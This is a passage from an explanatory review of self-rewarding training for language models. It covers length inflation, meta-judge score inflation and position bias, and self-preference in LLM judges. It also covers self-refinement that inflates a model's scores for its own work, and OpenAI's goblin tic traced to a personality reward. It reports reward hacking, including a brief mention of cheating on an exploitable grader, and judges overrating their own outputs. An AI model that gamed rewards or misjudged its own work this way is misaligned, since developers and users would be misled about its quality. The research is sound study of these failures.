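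These effects can also appear when the judge is a separate model. Zhou and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with Skywork, a separate reward model, and answers grew by 37% over three rounds, compared with 24% under the model's own written scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with an outside judge, AutoJ-13B. In the last round, the ordinary win rate rose from 28.1% to 28.9%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 21.4% to 19.6%.

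The training method also affected answer length. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a version in which the model was trained to imitate its own highest-rated answers, without using rejected ones. Its answers grew by 12% over four rounds, compared with 42% when training used pairs of best and worst answers. Training on pairs reinforces whatever distinguishes the best answer from the worst, including length if the judge favours longer answers.

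The same growth appears in newer reinforcement learning. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes models trained on legal and financial questions with a range of AI judges. Average answer length grew from about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, whichever judge supplied the reward. These runs had no effective penalty for moving away from the starting model. A poor reward can also shorten answers, as in another run where they fell from 808 tokens to about one.

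Using an outside judge therefore does not stop answers from getting longer. When a model judges itself, the judge can also change from round to round, and a July 2024 study measured how much.

### A model that judges its own judgments

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues set out to train the judge as well as the policy. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it initial training in judging. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer 11 times, using the same rubric as the original 2024 paper. They used the average scores to choose which answers became training pairs.

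The model then took on a third role, the *meta-judge*. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues picked the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The meta-judge read two of the written judgments of that answer and decided which had applied the rubric more accurately. After many comparisons, the researchers ranked the judgments with a rating system like the one used for chess players. They then used the best and worst judgments as a DPO pair to train the model as a judge.

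Wu and colleagues expected the order of the two judgments to affect the meta-judge's choice, so they showed each pair in both orders and gave less weight to wins from the favoured position. If 70 wins went to the judgment shown first and 30 to the one shown second, each first-place win counted 0.3 and each second-place win 0.7, so each position contributed a total of 21. The meta-judge also tended to pick longer judgments, so they discarded pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

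On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, four rounds of training with the meta-judge raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.9% for the original Llama model to 39.4%. Training without the meta-judge raised it to 35.5%.

### A rule against long answers

Wu and colleagues also changed how the answers were paired. The original method took the highest and lowest scores. Theirs treated answers with similar scores as equally good and used length to choose between them. A setting called ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, fixed how close the scores had to be:

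- choose the shortest answer that scores at least (1 − ρ) × highest + ρ × lowest
- reject the longest answer that scores at most (1 − ρ) × lowest + ρ × highest

Suppose the scores for one prompt run from 3.0 to 4.6 and ρ is 0.4. The first limit is 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 3.96, and the second is 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 4.6 = 3.64. Here is how the rule would treat seven invented answers:

| Score | Length in characters | Original method | With ρ = 0.4 |
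|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 2,600 | Chosen | |
| 4.4 | 2,100 | | |
| 4.0 | 1,500 | | Chosen |
| 3.8 | 1,900 | | |
| 3.5 | 2,300 | | Rejected |
| 3.2 | 1,400 | | |
| 3.0 | 1,100 | Rejected | |

The original method would train the model to prefer an answer 1,500 characters longer than its rival, while the new rule would favor one 800 characters shorter. But the new rule also weakens the contrast in quality, because it shrinks the gap in score from 1.6 points to 0.5.

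To test the rule, Wu and colleagues repeated the fourth round of the version without a meta-judge at different settings of ρ. Answers averaged 2,063 characters with ρ at 0, which switches the rule off, and 1,806 with ρ at 0.3. Without the rule, the ordinary win rate was higher (36.1% against 32.0%), but the length-controlled rate was lower (34.7% against 35.8%). So the extra credit GPT-4 gave the longer answers disappeared once the score took length into account.

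Dropping every pair whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters worked less well. It held the average length to 1,982 characters, but the length-controlled win rate fell to 32.9%.

Wu and colleagues had to tighten the rule as training went on. For the full method, they set ρ to 0 in the first round, 0.32 in the second and third, and 0.4 in the fourth. In the fourth round, answers would have averaged 2,212 characters with the rule off, up from 2,064 the round before. With ρ at 0.4, they averaged 2,003. The judge evidently still favored longer answers, and the rule was offsetting that preference.

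But answers don't always grow quickly, even when the judge favours long ones. The version without a meta-judge ran with ρ at 0 for its first three rounds, and its answers stayed between 1,940 and 1,983 characters. However, it started from a model that already wrote answers of about 1,900 characters, and it had a cut-off for very long answers in at least the first round.

*SERL* (2025), a later self-judging method, builds length into the reward. It compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and weights each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 2,000-character answer's win over a 1,000-character one counts half, while a win for the shorter answer counts double. This weighting discourages length more strongly than Wu and colleagues' rule, which uses length only to compare answers with similar scores, and could penalize detail that a user needs.

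### How the judge changed

Length control addressed the policy's tendency to write longer answers. The judge's behavior was also shifting, and a single round of training changed it sharply.

When two judgments gave the same answer different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher score 63.04% of the time before that round and 97.68% of the time afterwards, a 25-fold increase in the odds. Its choices trained the judge to give higher scores, and the same model then served as a meta-judge with an even stronger preference for high scores.

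Wu and colleagues had successive judges score the same set of answers, written by the original Llama model. The average rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Because the answers were the same each time, the whole increase came from changes in the judge.

A uniform rise in scores would do no harm by itself, because DPO uses only the order of the answers. But once most answers score close to the maximum of 5, the judge has little room to separate good from excellent, and small random differences begin to determine which answer wins. For a while the judge still separated answers by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allowed only whole points. Wu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that its inflated scores had made it worse at telling answers apart.

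Position bias also grew. When two judgments gave the same score, the meta-judge picked the one shown first 47.79% of the time before training and 87.75% afterwards. Since it saw every pair in both orders, a consistent meta-judge would have picked the first exactly 50% of the time. The weighting described above could balance the total wins from each position, but it couldn't recover a real preference from a verdict that depended on order. Wu and colleagues stopped training the judge after two rounds and named position bias as an obstacle to further training.

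These are the two clearest cases of amplification in the self-rewarding work of this period. In both, a measured bias grew sharply when a model trained on its own judgments. But both biases were in the judge, and both results come from one 8-billion-parameter model. The policy's answers didn't lengthen to a comparable degree, because the pairing rule limited their growth.

On 580 human-ranked answers from Open Assistant, the judge agreed with the human order 63.2% of the time before the first round, 57.7% after it and 66.6% after the second. By the fourth round, agreement had fallen back to 63.0%. Wu and colleagues suspect it fell because the model's answers had moved too far from the human-written ones in the test.

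The fall from 66.6% happened in rounds three and four, when only the policy was being trained. Yuan and colleagues had seen judging improve under the same conditions. When the same weights act as both policy and judge, training the policy also changes the judge and can make it better or worse.

The judge's agreement with GPT-4 changed differently from its agreement with humans. On 170 pairs of answers by the original Llama model, it agreed with GPT-4 51.5% of the time before the first round and 57.4% after the fourth. The human and GPT-4 tests used different answers, and 170 pairs is a small sample, so this doesn't prove that the judge was moving closer to GPT-4's judgments and further from people's. It does mean that agreement with a strong model is a poor substitute for agreement with humans.

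### Repair by comparing successive versions

Other researchers tried to make the self-generated labels more reliable. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, worked with Llama models of about 7 billion parameters, which were too weak to score answers well from a written rubric. They used an internal reward instead:

reward(y) = log π_now(y) − log π_start(y)

Here π_now(y) is the current model's probability of writing answer y, and π_start(y) is the probability before training began. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely, so the reward depends even more closely on the model's own habits. If training has doubled the probability of a stock phrase, an answer containing it scores log 2, or about 0.69, higher than an otherwise equal answer, and the next round of training makes the phrase more likely still.

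Plain self-rewarding with this reward went badly wrong. Wang, He and colleagues ran five rounds on Llama 3 and measured average accuracy on five benchmarks of science, common sense and mathematics:

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

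After the first round, the plain version lost 0.3 points, then 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0. Many experiments stopped after two rounds, which here would have missed nearly all of the damage. These results come from a single run with one kind of reward, but the accelerating decline is what one would expect if each round's errors made the next round's labels worse.

CREAM gives the labels less weight when successive versions of the model disagree. The current and previous models each rank the same five answers, which gives ten pairs to compare. If they agree on eight of the pairs, the consistency rate for that prompt is 0.8. The method averages this rate over all prompts. If the average is 0.8, training gives a weight of 0.8 to the usual label and 0.2 to the reversed one, much like the soft labels that Bai and colleagues used.

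The rankings became steadier. By the second round, the consistency rate was 0.92 with CREAM and 0.46 without it. In the first round, the rate with CREAM was only 0.39, which under its formula means that training leaned slightly towards the answers the model had ranked last. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points in that round, so it is hard to credit that gain to better labels.

Steadiness is also a limited test of quality. If both versions overrate the same phrase, they will agree, and CREAM will treat the label as reliable. CREAM can filter out noise but can't detect a bias that persists from one round to the next. Benchmarks with fixed answers wouldn't reveal such a bias either, unless it reduced accuracy.

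### Repair by comparing two rewards in one model

Zhou and colleagues looked for disagreement within a single version of the model. A model trained with DPO can judge answers either by giving a written verdict when asked to compare them or by the internal reward that CREAM uses. In plain self-rewarding training on Mistral-7B, the two methods disagreed on roughly half of all pairs, no better than chance.

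The method trains the two to agree and uses a pair of answers for DPO only when both pick the same one. To reduce position bias, the model gives its written verdict under two sets of instructions and with the answers in both orders. The method also penalizes length in the later rounds.

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0% in three rounds, while plain self-rewarding ended at 24.0%. Final answers averaged 2,161 characters, compared with 2,871 for plain self-rewarding. On the weaker Mistral-7B, the win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, but the average answer roughly doubled in length, from 953 characters to 1,941. Removing the length penalty from the last round raised the average only to 2,083.

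On RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs with fixed labels, the model was right more often when the two rewards agreed than when either was used alone. But both rewards come from the same weights and may share a bias, and once training forces them to agree, their agreement is weaker evidence that the model is right.

### Repair by comparing past and future versions

Wang, Wang and colleagues studied a different problem, which is that a model's worst answers improve along with its best. In their plain self-rewarding run, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. They show mathematically that when the model's internal representations of the two answers become nearly identical, the DPO update shrinks towards zero.

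This naturally limits amplification. Once every answer shows a habit, the answers in a pair no longer differ in it, so training can't reinforce it further. That may be partly why answer length levelled off in their run.

Their fix restores the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. The rejected answer comes from the initial model whenever that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. They then train a temporary "future" model on these pairs and use it to write new answers. If its best answer scores higher than the current model's best, that answer becomes the chosen one. Finally, they train the current model on the improved pairs.

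Two rounds of this raised Llama 3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval to 29.4%. Four rounds of the plain method, which needed about the same computing power, reached 19.7%. The length-controlled win rate also rose, from 19.9% to 27.9%. Answers averaged 2,063 characters, compared with 1,882 for the plain method.

The repair may also weaken the restraint on the model's habits. Suppose a phrase appears in 2% of the initial model's answers and 40% of the current model's, and it doesn't affect the judge's scores. If both answers in a pair come from the current model, the phrase is equally likely to appear in the chosen and the rejected answer. If the rejected answer comes from the initial model, then among pairs where only one answer has the phrase, it will be the chosen answer 97% of the time. Training would reinforce the phrase even though the judge was neutral. Wang, Wang and colleagues didn't track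 individual phrases, so this remains a prediction, but the longer answers are consistent with it.

### Which results people checked

Only Yuan and colleagues had people compare the policy's answers, using 50 instructions. Wu and colleagues tested their judge against human rankings but used GPT-4 to evaluate the answers.

The three proposed fixes were evaluated with even less human input. Wang, He and colleagues used benchmarks with known answers and comparisons by GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 models as evaluators, along with tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Wang, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o and benchmarks of reasoning, factual knowledge and programming. No judge can inflate scores on questions with known answers, and these scores support the claim that CREAM prevented a collapse in accuracy. They don't measure whether people would like the resulting style.

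The evidence on style comes almost entirely from GPT-4 models, whose preference for longer answers was already well known. AlpacaEval corrects for this preference with its length-controlled win rate, but it has no similar correction for a preference for headings, reassurance or the voice of an AI assistant. A repaired model could therefore pick up any of these habits and still appear to improve.

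## Why models favour familiar writing, 2024–2026

Saito and colleagues argue that self-preference is less of a worry in AI feedback. Their argument holds only if judges respond to who wrote an answer. If judges respond to familiar wording instead, self-preference can drive a feedback loop in training.

### Telling favouritism from good judgment

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a model picks its own answer over another model's. This is weak evidence of bias, because a model that writes better answers should pick them more often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model whose answers are always better than a much weaker model's can judge every pair correctly and still look biased.

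Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, correct for this by subtracting an estimate of quality. Let q be the true lead of the judge's own answer over its rival's, and b the extra credit the judge gives its own work. Their measure, the DBG score, is

DBG = average of [σ(q + b) − σ(q)]

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a lead in score into a chance of winning. The first term is the judge's win rate for its own answers. The second is the win rate an unbiased judge would give them, which they estimated from the combined votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

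The correction can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. On everyday prompts, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers, although it appeared to favour them when its judgments were compared with Llama 3.1-70B's. Qwen preferred its own answers to Llama's 52.3% of the time and Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time, but the reference judges preferred Qwen's 54.5% of the time. Small models did much worse. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters overrated its own answers by 41.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. The reference judges agreed with people on 74 of 100 test pairs, and the score can't detect a bias that these judges share with the model being tested.

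*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' judgements with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. The difference, 0.52, was the highest self-preference score of the eight models tested.

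Yet the same counts show that GPT-4 chose its own answer in 89.9% of these comparisons, and people chose it in 87.6%. By that standard, GPT-4 overrated itself by about two percentage points. The larger figure partly reflects how often people preferred GPT-4's answers. A judge that picked GPT-4's answer at random 87.6% of the time would have scored 0.75.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that differences in answer quality can similarly distort measures of a judge's bias towards its own model family. They had four families judge one another's answers in 9,312 trials, with no judge scoring its own text. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen's bias was +16.0 points and that of Yi, a family from the Chinese company 01.AI, was −0.4, but Qwen's answers were also the best and Yi's the worst. When they instead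 compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both showed a bias of 7.6 points, Gemma 8.4 and Llama 3.4.

### Where the preference is justified

Some tasks don't need reference judges because a program can check the answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven fixed rivals in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Models that solved more problems also preferred their own answers more, and this preference was mostly justified. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own.

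When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, the same model still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to choose their own answer over a correct one. Longer reasoning before the verdict made this less common.

Part of that stubbornness may be unrelated to authorship. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may make it again while judging, and would then accept the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. In a training loop, either kind of error rewards the policy for repeating its mistake.

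Style has no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 everyday prompts. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The measure was

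self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer in both orders − rate of choosing a given third-party answer in both orders

The second rate, used as the baseline, came from equal pairs in which neither answer was the judge's own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Both models were good at picking the better answer when the difference was large, so better judgment didn't guarantee neutrality.

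Yang and colleagues' baseline mostly removes the effect of a judge's indecision, because it averages over answers written by many models. They present it as a way to remove general preferences for style, but if a judge prefers numbered lists and its own answers contain more of them, that preference still counts as self-preference. This makes the measure a weaker test of whether a judge favours answers because they are its own, though a preference for its own style is what could drive a training loop.

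The nine negative results also matter because a judge that systematically marks down its own style could make that style rarer. A self-rewarding loop therefore does not have to start by pushing the model towards its own habits.

### Recognition, predictability or style

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognize it. They used news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The models' self-preference changed roughly linearly with their ability to recognize their own summaries.

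Recognition could be the cause, but there are other possible explanations. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, and those models fell on the same line, so the line is less likely to depend on something specific to recognition training. But both scores were calculated from the models' confidence in their choices, and training made the models more confident in general, which could have moved the scores together.

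In a separate test, Panickssery and colleagues told the models who had written each summary but swapped the names, changing only the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both preferred the summary wrongly labelled as their own on one of the two collections of articles. There was no clear effect on the other collection or with Llama 2. The researchers say the correlation between models recognising their own summaries and preferring them doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

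Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler cause, low *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and a model's own text tends to score low. The researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the model judges' choices with people's. Most judges favoured the more predictable answer, and several did so more strongly than people did.

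At the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own text about as often as they chose other models' text. This suggests that familiar wording is enough to produce the bias, even if a judge doesn't recognize its own work. However, the test left out GPT-4, the model with the highest bias score, because its perplexity values weren't available.

Later evidence is mixed. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability to each word fragment in text from their own model family as to fragments in other families' text. Accounting for this predictability reduced their estimate of the family bias by 61%. They describe this as a statistical association, not proof of cause. But Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference was more closely associated with self-recognition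 and answer length than with perplexity. Their judges marked answers against checklists, which may reduce the effect of familiar wording on the verdict.

Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either attractive or humorous, while keeping the content much the same. With the attractive style, the DBG score of the base version of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. With the humorous style, the score of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4% to 5.9%. Surface style therefore explains much of the bias in the first case and less in the second.

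Researchers also trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Their DBG scores were 2.1% and 1.1%, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions, which had learned from different data. The lower scores are an improvement for evaluation but may not be for training. If two models learn to write alike, neither can favour its own writing over the other's, so the score would fall even if both still overrated the same phrase.

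Predictability and style are the explanations that matter most when a model supplies its own training rewards, because two answers from the same policy can differ in either but always have the same author.

### Relatives count too

Writing from a related model can also be familiar to a judge. Li and colleagues call one result *preference leakage*: a student model picks up another model's habits from training data, and a judge related to that other model then rewards them. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that writes the data: the two are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family. Their scores for different judges showed the strongest bias when the two were the same model and weaker bias when they were less closely related.

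The smallest students showed the most leakage. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly learn features that recur often, such as formatting, while larger ones learn more of the substance. Leakage also increased with the share of training data from the related model and was stronger on subjective questions. The judges had trouble recognizing their own students' answers, which again suggests that they were responding to familiar features rather than knowingly favouring their students. Scores may also pass on hidden traits, but this experiment measured only which answers judges preferred.

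### What reduces the bias

Yang and colleagues tried to weaken the effect of overall style by having the judge choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This cut the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favoured their own answers, but LongCat's fell by 69.9% and the other three averaged a drop of less than a fifth. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse, although longer reasoning had helped on problems with checkable answers.

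Pombal and colleagues tested checklists whose items a program could verify, such as whether an answer avoids commas. They measured the bias as a ratio:

self-preference ratio = wrong passes on the judge's own answers ÷ wrong passes on unrelated models' answers

Both quantities are rates over the items that an answer truly fails. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming tests, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20. It judged 97% of all items correctly, so the ratio compares two small error rates, but the bias mostly persisted when the researchers compared items of similar difficulty. On the simpler instructions, its ratio was 1.47, but the interval included 1.

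Checklists still produced much less self-preference than direct comparisons between two answers. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced it further but did not eliminate it. On medical conversations, where people wrote the checklist items and many were subjective, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points out of 100 too high relative to such a panel. Items about communication were among the most prone to this bias, so a checklist may be an unreliable way to control tone.

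### Ten rounds of revision without training

The effect of self-preference can grow even when no model changes. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied *self-refinement*, in which a model with fixed weights criticizes its own answer, rewrites it and keeps the new version only if it gives that version a higher score.

In one test, three models translated sentences from Yoruba into English and revised each translation ten times. Each translation started at 0 and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, with a minimum score of −25. One graduate student scored 50 translations from each model before and after the revisions. The table shows how far each model's score for its own translations exceeded the student's.

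| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 points | 21.9 points |
| Gemini | 9.6 points | 17.6 points |

The human scores for quality did not measurably improve, although an automatic measure of fluency rose. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice cured of diabetes as one about rats that had developed it. Over two revisions it kept the error and mainly changed small words, such as replacing "added" with "clarified" and then "elaborated". The score GPT-4 gave its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score began and ended at −11.

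Some of this growth would happen with any imperfect judge. If scores contain random errors, choosing the highest-scoring version tends to favour one whose score is too high. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern when a model chose the best of several translations, as in self-rewarding training. Llama 2 7B's scores exceeded the estimated true scores by 8.75 points for a single translation and by 20.9 for the best of 32. These results show that more selection by the same judge widens the gap between its scores and the true ones, but not that the judge became more biased.

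Evidence also suggests that models' scoring errors favour their own style. Xu and colleagues had each model paraphrase 100 translations by another system. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the original translations too low, but every model scored its own paraphrases more generously, even though paraphrasing had mostly lowered their quality.

All three models improved over five rounds and showed less bias when a separate program with access to correct translations pointed out their errors without supplying corrections. Larger size also helped, since the bias of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 levelled off after about five rounds while that of the two smaller versions kept growing.

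### When the reward is the model's own likelihood

Suppose a judge rewards predictability and nothing else. The reward for an answer y is then the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, log π(y). The best policy from the earlier algebra is proportional to reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If the current policy is also the reference, this becomes

next policy(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(log π(y)/β) = π(y)^(1 + 1/β)

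Each round raises every answer's probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one. This shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

With β = 1, the power is 2. If a model can phrase something in only two ways and uses one of them 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Squaring them gives 2.25 to 1, or 69%, and two more rounds raise that to 84% and then 96%. If the judge is a frozen copy of the initial policy, the reward stays at the original log-probability, and the powers after the first three rounds are 2, 3 and 4 instead of 2, 4 and 8.

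| Starting share, and judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, judge updated each round | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| 60%, judge frozen | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| 20%, judge updated each round | 5.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 20%, judge frozen | 5.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Such a loop reinforces common habits and removes rare ones. In the earlier example, a tic in 2% of answers grew because the judge gave it a bonus, whereas this loop would remove it.

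The arithmetic also applies to whole answers, so a common habit can still fade if it is spread across many different answers. A habit lasts best when it belongs to the model's single most likely answer. Suppose a model has 60 different answers that open with a compliment, each with a probability of 1%, and one plain answer with a probability of 40%. After one squaring, the plain answer's share rises to 96%, and the compliments' combined share falls from 60% to about 4%.

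Real judges also respond to quality. If the reward is a quality score plus a weight λ times log π(y), the next policy is proportional to π(y)^(1 + λ/β) × exp(quality(y)/β). When λ is a tenth of β and two phrasings are equally good, a phrasing used 60% of the time rises to 61% after one round and 74% after ten. The λ term also slows the growth of a rare tic. With the earlier bonus of 0.5β, one round raises the tic from 2% to about 2.2%, compared with 3.3% without the λ term.

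Awuni and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how strongly judges prefer familiar writing. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's predictability relative to its rival raised the log-odds of a judge's support by 0.144. For two otherwise equal answers, that raises the chance of support from 50% to about 54%. As a reward bonus with β = 0.1, it would multiply an answer's odds by about four. However, their pairs came from different model families, and two answers from one policy usually differ less in predictability.

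### What the 2026 guarantees cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses the pure version of this loop, in which the reward is log π(y) and the reference is the latest policy. (Its training loss gives a power of 1 + 1/β. One of its equations inverts β and would give 1 + β, but the two agree at β = 1.) Its proofs cover training on a limited number of sampled answers, which is harder than applying the formula exactly.

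The central quantity is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. It is 2 if that answer has a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, and 10,000 if the model always spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 answers. In that case, a sample of a few thousand answers may not contain the most likely one, and the paper proves that no method can reliably make the model confident in a single round.

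The problem fades over many rounds. The main theorem puts an upper bound on the share of prompts for which the final model's most likely answer has a probability below a chosen level, such as 90%. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per round. The part of the bound that depends on the initial model's lack of confidence falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

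The theorem needs strong assumptions. The set of models that training can reach must include the ideal one. In every round and on every prompt, the most likely answer must keep a minimum probability and a clear lead over the runner-up. The penalty must also be weak, with β no larger than roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, β is at most about 0.01 and the power is at least about 101, so a single exact update would make a phrasing with 60% probability nearly certain.

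The paper defines the "optimal" answer as the one the model is most likely to give. The theorem does not require that answer to be correct, useful or preferred by people. A model that starts out giving a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time satisfies the guarantee by learning to give the wrong one almost every time.

This also limits the paper's suggestion that the process protects against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The effect of the initial model's uncertainty fades, but raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so under exact updates the answer that was most likely at the start remains most likely in every later round.

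## Habits traced to a reward in working models, 2025–2026

In 2026, two companies described how rewards had changed their own models' writing. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to one of its training rewards. Gnani.AI, an Indian company, trained a model using a judge's scores as the reward and found that the model often failed to translate into English when asked.

### OpenAI's search for the goblins

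OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that took several months. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare.

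The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and staff found that goblin mentions were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions were to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as common in a Nerdy response as in any other.

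A playful prompt alone could produce some of that. To check whether training contributed, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For the same task, they compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher.

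Because the audit compared answers to the same task, the higher rewards can't be explained by goblins appearing more often in easier tasks. GRPO also scores each answer relative to others for the same task. But answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, so the audit doesn't prove that the word itself earned the extra reward. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the rewards were.

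### How the habit spread

During training, the Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. As goblins became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in others. The earlier algebra predicts no change in answers without the prompt, because it treats each prompt separately.

The same weights produce Nerdy and ordinary answers, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others. This spread is easy to miss. If mentions of goblins rose tenfold in both, from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.1% of ordinary ones, few users would notice the change in ordinary answers.

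The habit could also spread through training data, because developers often fine-tune models on model-written answers. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers become fine-tuning examples, and the model then produces goblins even more readily. Staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

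Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far such a habit spreads through imitation alone. They fine-tuned small models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, using one system prompt for all the examples, and then tried other prompts. When they trained with the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt, where the share of answers mentioning goblins was 61.9 percentage points higher than under others. When they trained Llama 3.1-8B with "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely, appearing in 50.5% of answers under other prompts compared with 60.1% under the training prompt.

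A model's training history can change the outcome, which may explain why the first result seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience. In another test, Zhao and colleagues taught a model the habit without a system prompt, then trained it again with one. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three system prompts.

| How the model learned the habit | With that system prompt | With other prompts |
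|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a system prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without one, then with one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the last row, the second stage used a single system prompt, yet it raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI if ordinary answers already mentioned goblins occasionally when the Nerdy training began. But the experiment used small models that learned from examples, so the comparison with a large model trained on rewards is loose.

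Zhao and colleagues also tried to contain the habit by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers under its default prompt. In the Llama model trained as a "helpful assistant", the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1% without reducing them under the training prompt. In reinforcement learning on programming problems with an exploitable grader, a version of the penalty reduced cheating from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy.

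### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did in answers outside Nerdy. GPT-5.5's training had started before staff found the cause, and retiring the personality in ChatGPT couldn't undo what the new model was learning.

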